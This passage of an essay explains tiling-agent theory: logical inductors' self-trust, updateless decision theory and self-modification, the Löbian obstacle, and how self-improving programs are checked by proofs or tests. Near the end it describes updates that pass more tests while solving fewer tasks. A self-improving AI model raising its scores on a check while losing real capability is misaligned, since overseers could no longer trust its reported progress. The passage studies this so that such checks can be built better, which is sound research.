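This helps with A1's worry that A0 might find a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. Let φₙ be the statement that PA has no proof of 3 × 5 = 12 with at most f(n) symbols, where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. Each φₙ is a theorem, because PA can check all the proofs up to a given length. A logical inductor therefore becomes almost certain that searches up to these lengths will fail. It never becomes certain that PA is consistent, because its probability for a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly between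 0 and 1.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later self

A logical inductor also learns its own current probabilities, with an error that shrinks over time. It treats sentences like H in much the same way as the 2013 system. Let Hₙ be the sentence "The price of Hₙ on day n is below 30 cents." Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 30 cents, because the share would pay $1, and sell if it were clearly above. The price of Hₙ therefore approaches 30 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably predict which side of 30 cents it will be on.

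The results about later beliefs concern logical inductors over a consistent theory that can represent computable functions, such as PA. They apply to any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write out efficiently. A function f picks a later day m = f(n) for each day n. It must always pick a day after n, and the time needed to compute f(n) must be at most polynomial in f(n). Let Eₙ be the expected value of a quantity according to the inductor's prices on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows,

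Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)) approaches 0.

They call this "no expected net update". It is an approximate version of the averaging rule that follows from van Fraassen's Reflection principle, and it also covers what the reasoner learns by calculating. For example, let φₙ say that a certain digit of π, too far along to calculate by day n, is a 7. If no efficient method can predict such digits, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.1. By day m, the inductor may have calculated the digit and become almost certain one way or the other. On day n it therefore gives a probability of about 0.1 to ending up near 1 and about 0.9 to ending up near 0, so the average of its possible future probabilities is still about 0.1.

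An agent could satisfy the averaging rule and still distrust its later self. Suppose it gives φ a probability of 0.5 today and thinks tomorrow's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, as the rule requires. But the agent might believe that φ is false if tomorrow's probability is 0.9 and true if it is 0.1.

The self-trust theorem rules this out in the long run. Roughly, it states that

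Pₙ(φₙ | Pₘ(φₙ) > p) is at least about p.

A logical inductor's probability for φ, given that it will later assign φ a probability above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if its current probability for φ is low.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the theorem from their other results, but we can also see why it holds by describing a trader that would profit if it failed. Take p = 0.9. Suppose the inductor assigns a 50% chance to its later probability for φ exceeding 0.9, but only a 30% chance to this happening and φ being true. Then, conditional on its later probability exceeding 0.9, it gives φ a probability of only 0.6. The trader can profit from this as follows.

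1. On day n, it pays 30 cents for a contract worth $1 if φ is true and the later probability exceeds 0.9.
2. It also sells nine-tenths of a contract worth $1 if the later probability exceeds 0.9, whether or not φ is true. It receives 45 cents for this, so it is 15 cents ahead.
3. On day m, the later probability is known. If it is 0.9 or less, both contracts are worthless, and the trader keeps its 15 cents.
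4. If the later probability is above 0.9, the trader can sell the contract it bought for more than 90 cents. It uses 90 cents of this to buy back what it sold, and again keeps at least 15 cents.

If such opportunities kept arising, the trader could exploit the market by repeating this forever while limiting how much it had at stake at any time. The condition on f ensures that the trader can recognise day m when it arrives. The argument is much like van Fraassen's Dutch book, except that the bookmaker is an efficient program and needs endless opportunities in order to win.

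### Why the threshold has to be gradual

The trader just described switches abruptly at 0.9, which the rules do not allow. More fundamentally, a theorem with a sharp threshold would be false. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be less than 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, then φ is false. On that supposition, the inductor should therefore give φ a probability of about 0, but sharp self-trust would require at least 0.5.

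The actual theorem replaces the threshold with a gradual scale. For each day n, choose a threshold pₙ and a small margin δₙ. The weight wₙ is 0 if the later probability is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is above pₙ + δₙ. In between, wₙ rises in a straight line, so it equals (Pₘ(φₙ) − pₙ)/δₙ. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is then

Eₙ(φₙ × wₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ) − εₙ,

where the error εₙ approaches 0 as n grows. The margins must be positive rational numbers that a program can compute efficiently. The thresholds are rational probabilities, and they may depend on the market's prices up to day n if the dependence is continuous and efficiently computable.

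In the paradoxical case, the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5. If it is 0.5001 and the margin is 0.01, the weight is only 0.01, so the case in which sharp trust fails counts for almost nothing. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductor gives φ a very low probability on the condition that its later probability for φ is exactly 0.5, but a probability of roughly 0.5 on the condition that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5. The inductor can therefore expect to do better than its later self on a paradox while trusting its later self on ordinary questions.

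To get a conditional probability from the theorem, we divide by Eₙ(wₙ), the expected weight. The result is informative only if the expected weight does not shrink towards zero. If the inductor is almost certain that its later probability will not exceed the threshold, the error can be larger than both of the other terms. The theorem then gives little guidance about what the inductor should think if its later probability does exceed the threshold.

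### What the guarantees leave open

All these guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if we replaced all its probabilities with 0 on its first million days, or on any other finite number of days. So we can't use the self-trust theorem to determine whether an inductor trusts itself on a particular day about a particular sentence.

There is also no general way to find out how long we have to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take every theorem and margin of error and compute a day after which the theorem's probability will stay within that margin of 1. Such a program would let us decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their algorithm for practical use. It is extremely slow, and it cannot be made to focus on the questions that matter for a decision.

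Another limitation is that the later self in these theorems is the output of a fixed program on a later day. It cannot forget a published theorem, since the deductive process never withdraws one. But an embedded agent's hardware may stop running that program, and the agent, like the person about to take Christensen's drug, may have good evidence that this will happen. The self-trust theorem gives the agent no reason to trust whatever program replaces the original.

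Even for an agent that keeps running the same program, trusting its later beliefs is not the same as trusting its later choices. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) connect the two in *Deference Done Better*. They propose a principle called Total Trust for deferring to an expert who may be unsure of their own probabilities. It requires that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

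This has the same one-sided form as the self-trust theorem, but its threshold is sharp and it holds exactly, not just in the limit. It also applies to all quantities, not just the truth or falsity of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for logical inductors, for quantities between 0 and 1 and again with gradual weights. In their example, the quantity is the value of a bundle of goods. If the inductor supposes that it will later value the bundle at more than 70 cents, its present estimate of the value should match the later estimate it expects on that supposition.

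Dorst and colleagues show that Total Trust is equivalent to preferring, in every decision problem, to let the expert's opinions determine the choice. In their decision problems, each option's payoff depends on the state of the world but not on how the agent makes its choice. This excludes the threat to retaliate against a partner who breaks a contract, because the partner's behaviour depends on what they expect the agent to do. A logical inductor provides only estimates, so a decision theory built on one has to add a rule for choosing.

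## When will an agent leave its future decisions unmodified?

An agent that fully trusts its later self's beliefs may still want to change that self's decisions. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor of the agent, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows these rules in advance.

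Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. But after heads, an agent that updates on the coin sees that paying will only cost it $10, so it refuses. Its beliefs are accurate, since the coin did land heads. Yet before the flip, the agent would spend up to $45 on a device that forces its later self to pay. So it does not trust its later self in Demski and colleagues' sense of the word.

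The two most popular decision theories both recommend refusing. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by their effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. An agent that follows either theory would rewrite itself before the flip if it could, so neither theory is reflectively consistent. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for help with this research, Demski writes that requiring tiling rules out most existing decision theories.

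This does not prove that paying is right, since someone who has just seen heads can fairly reply that the $100 is no longer available. But an agent that thinks this way has a reason to change its own design, and anyone who wants the design to last has to remove that reason.

### Choosing what one would have committed to

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells the agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It evaluates every action with the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. In the original version, UDT 1.0, the agent responds to an observation o with the action a that maximises

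E(u | my response to o is a),

where u is utility and E is the expected value according to the prior. After heads, the agent compares $45 for "I pay when Omega asks" with $0 for "I refuse when Omega asks", and pays. Demski and colleagues compare this to maximising the total welfare of all the agent's possible selves. The self that sees heads gives up $10 so that the self that sees tails can have $100.

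UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. We then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask it to choose again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

Pressing green twice is best. But suppose the agent assigns probability q to pressing red in the other round. Then red is worth 5q dollars and green is worth 10(1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is above 2/3. An agent that strongly expects itself to press red will press red in both rounds and get only $5.

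In 2010 Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. A policy is a table that gives a response to every possible observation. UDT 1.1 compares all such tables, finds that "green, green" is worth $10, and follows it.

### Why choosing a whole policy makes trust unnecessary

To study whether an agent would modify itself, Demski and colleagues add self-modifying actions to the model. These actions overwrite one or more entries in the agent's policy. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot could alter its circuits with a soldering iron, or it could convincingly pretend to do so.

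Any policy with self-modifications then has an equivalent without them. To construct it, we replace each self-modifying action with its twin and write into the table the responses that the action would have forced. The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, so no policy with self-modifications is better than every policy without them. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

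Some assumption of this kind, which Demski and colleagues call fairness, is necessary because an environment could otherwise punish agents for keeping their design. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish it for being a C++ program instead of a Python program.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response in advance. The agent never has to trust its later self, because that self only looks up its instructions. An embedded agent cannot work out every response beforehand, so the theorem does not address the difficulty that the Vingean principle was meant to capture.

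### Trusting a choice one has not yet made

UDT 1.0 works out each response when it is needed, so it is a better test of trust. But an agent that expects to press red would willingly lock its other choice to green, so a theorem for UDT 1.0 must exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues first assume that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each response in that policy also looks at least as good by itself. This gives a short proof, but they call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

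Their main theorem instead has the agent reason about how its later self will decide. Suppose the agent is considering a self-modifying action m that forces it to give response b to some later observation. An ordinary action is one that does not modify the agent. Call a present ordinary action and a later response the best pair if together they have the highest expected utility. The theorem needs five assumptions:

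- Limited Self-Modification: m changes exactly one response, and b is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: m is worth exactly as much as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to respond with b anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: if the agent supposes only that its later response will be the one in the best pair, whatever that is, it can expect at least as much utility as the best pair offers.
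- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that its later response will be the one that UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know which one that is.

E(a, b) is the expected utility of doing a now and b later, and E(a) is the expected utility of doing a now with the later response left open. The proof shows that E(m) is no higher than E(a) for the best ordinary action a.

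1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, E(m) = E(m′, b), where m′ is the harmless twin of m.
2. Since m′ is an ordinary action, E(m′, b) is at most the value of the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the value of the best pair is at most E(a, "whichever response is in the best pair") for some ordinary action a.
4. By Action Coordination, we can replace "whichever response is in the best pair" with "whichever response looks best by itself".
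5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that its later response will be the one that looks best by itself. Supposing this changes nothing, so the value is just E(a).

In counterfactual mugging, let m be the act of binding oneself to pay after heads. Binding oneself is worth $45, and so is paying without having bound oneself. A UDT 1.0 agent is certain that it will later make the choice that is best by its prior, which is to pay, so it gains nothing by binding itself. Step 5 fails for an agent that updates on the coin, because its later choice will not be the one that is best by its prior. Step 4 fails for a UDT 1.0 agent that expects to press red, because red looks best by itself even though the best pair includes green.

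Unlike the theorem for UDT 1.1, this one satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent approves a later choice by reasoning about the rule that will produce it. However, the theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. If modifying itself and leaving itself alone are equally good, the agent might do either, so its designer would also need a rule for breaking ties.

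### The price of the assumptions

Limited Self-Modification excludes most of the changes that a self-improving agent would want to make. For example, an agent that replaces its search method changes its responses to a huge number of observations at once. The theorem therefore does not apply to A1's original decision whether to build A0, a whole new agent. Demski and colleagues expect that the restriction can be relaxed a good deal, but not removed for agents that learn. An agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it cannot learn from experience whether such changes are good.

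The model also assumes that self-modifications always work as intended. In *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, that drops the special class of self-modifying actions. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its processor by falling down the stairs as well as by picking up a soldering iron. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

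Faith in Joint Argmax is harder to accept. A chess player might think they have an 80% chance of winning if they move their queen next turn, but only a 60% chance if they make whichever move they then find best. A player who has not yet compared the moves could easily hold both opinions, even though the best move should be at least as good as the queen move. They would then want to commit to the queen move now. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to value its future best choice as highly as if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues admit that this is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

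So the agent has to know, or overestimate, what its later choice will be worth, but it does not have to predict the choice itself. A person who hires an expert usually knows neither what the expert will choose nor what that choice will be worth. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The self-referential probabilities of Christiano and his colleagues could provide these, but no program can compute them exactly.

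### Why logical inductors do not yet supply a theorem

Logical inductors seem well suited to a more realistic theorem because they are computable and have sensible expectations about their own later beliefs. But UDT relies on the prior, and an inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything because it has not yet had time to compute better ones. An agent that always acted on those early probabilities would base all its decisions on arbitrary beliefs.

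Demski and colleagues suggest that such an agent should behave as if it had updated unless there is a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and all biases are equally likely. Omega shows the agent some practice flips, then flips the coin again. After heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. After tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it would have paid after heads. If Omega considers what the agent would have done given the same practice flips, UDT 1.1 estimates the bias from those flips and pays only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, above which the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the practice flips and pays, because the coin is fair on average.

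In both versions the agent follows the same rule, and it uses the evidence exactly when Omega's prediction does. An inductor-based agent should treat what it learns by calculation in the same way, but it is not clear what would count as an observation. Thinking for longer changes an inductor's beliefs without any new evidence from outside, so Demski and colleagues propose treating its complete state of belief as the observation. But a sentence listing all of an inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it currently assigns a probability to, so the inductor has no probabilities for the observations that UDT needs to compare.

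An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat extends the inductor's beliefs to these very long sentences. The agent would also need sensible beliefs about what follows from each possible response. Demski and colleagues only conjecture that some further conditions would provide these beliefs. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier defined a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

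*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) tries to prove tiling for an agent that updates. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program that will make its next choice. The proof assumes that the environment is fair and that "I take an action" has the same expected utility as the particular action the agent will take. The second assumption fails for a CDT agent that plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor. The agent always loses, but sees afterward that the other side of the coin would have won. It comes to assign an expected utility of 0.5 to both heads and tails, but 0 to "I take an action".

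The proof also requires that the agent can calculate what any rival program would do next. Suppose the agent is rewarded for performing a dance it only half remembers, and a rival program contains all the steps. The agent has a reason to turn itself into that program, even though the environment is fair. If it can calculate the program's next step, it can copy that step without modifying itself.

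This attempt does not give a theorem for logical inductors, because it needs exact equalities and an inductor satisfies them only in the limit. Small errors could also add up over a long chain of successors. The proof also fails for an agent that sometimes tries actions at random, which an agent has to do to keep its estimates for unusual actions meaningful. The proof's remaining assumption is that the agent can trust its later expectations even when it supposes that it will take a particular action. A commenter challenged this assumption, and the post's author became less confident that it holds in general.

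The research has since moved partly away from UDT. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a wiki entry that Demski edited in 2026, acknowledges that UDT in some senses does not learn. It describes a compromise in which the agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on what it sees. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Abram Demski* that he is also studying when one logical inductor should trust another. Both inductors do update, and one represents the progress of human science and philosophy while the other represents the progress of AI.

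### Does a self-improving AI need this theory?

The main argument for basing self-modification on proofs is that small risks add up. If an AI modifies itself a billion times and each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goal, we should expect about a thousand corruptions. Informal reasoning seems unlikely to make the risk per change small enough, while a formal proof might. The designers also couldn't check the millionth version in detail, because a far more capable system would have designed it. They would need a general argument that each version builds only safe successors, and the Löbian obstacle arises because each version would need to accept that argument too.

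One objection is that an AI can restrict itself to changes that are easy to verify. Engineers already prove useful facts about complex programs, even though no method works for all programs. This is a good answer for changes whose effects the AI can analyse directly, but it does not help much when the AI needs to know that a smarter successor will reason well about programs nobody has written yet. I think a better objection is that the calculation assumes errors are permanent. An AI that could detect and reverse a bad change would not need near-certainty about each one.

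One could also avoid the problem by keeping the top level of the system fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* would rather study systems with a "fixed meta level", in which the learning algorithm never changes but what it learns can become very powerful. It might be easier to show that such a system has the properties we want, because there is less to prove about self-modification. Another commenter objects that if we do not understand what the algorithm learns, we cannot rule out that it will produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement.

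Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach, and writes in that discussion that probabilistic results seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Demski would rather prove that a whole system has some safety property, and that the property tiles, than have the system prove that each of its actions is safe. Even Yudkowsky and Herreshoff deny in their draft that the obstacle will prevent anyone from building AI. The practical case for tiling theorems therefore depends on whether they can become realistic enough to guide design. MATS still describes advice for AI engineering as something the research would produce if it goes well.

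### Checking modifications with tests and proofs

Existing self-modifying systems rely on outside checks instead of tiling theorems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, rewrites its own code and tests the new versions on programming tasks. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility.

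*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working programming language whose programs can change the rules by which the language runs. Anyone, including a language model, can propose a change, but the system accepts it only if the proof checker Lean verifies a proof that everything that already worked will still work the same way. In one example, the system accepts a rule that lets a number act as multiplication by that number, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

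Programs can even change the conditions for accepting changes, but only with approval from the level above. Lean's proof-checking core remains trusted throughout, so the system never has to prove that its own proof checker is sound and thereby avoids the Löbian obstacle. The proofs show that a change doesn't harm existing programs, but they don't show that it makes the system better at achieving a goal.

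In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) define a gate as a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. Someone proposes an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, because it either accepts an update that scores no better or rejects one that does. A randomised gate also cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal.

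A gate that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound. But Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones. Proving that an update is an improvement may require proving that the old program would run forever without an answer, and no fixed proof system can prove every truth of this kind. A system that misses some good updates can still improve, so this limitation is milder than the Löbian obstacle, which prevents an agent from approving even a successor that is plainly as good as itself.

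The impossibility result does not apply to tests with a time limit. A gate can run each of a finite number of proposals for a fixed time and correctly pick one that scores better within that time, if there is one. The self-referring update is no longer a problem, because it would exceed the time limit if it ran the gate inside itself. But the gate measures only performance within the limit, which can rise while real performance falls.

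Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which a program passes more tests but can solve fewer tasks. The original program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to pass any test. The first update solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, so the test score rises from 0 to 1 while the number of solvable tasks falls from 10 to 9. Each further update has the same effect, and after five updates the program passes five tests but can solve only five tasks. Every update meets the gate's criterion because it raises the test score. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.
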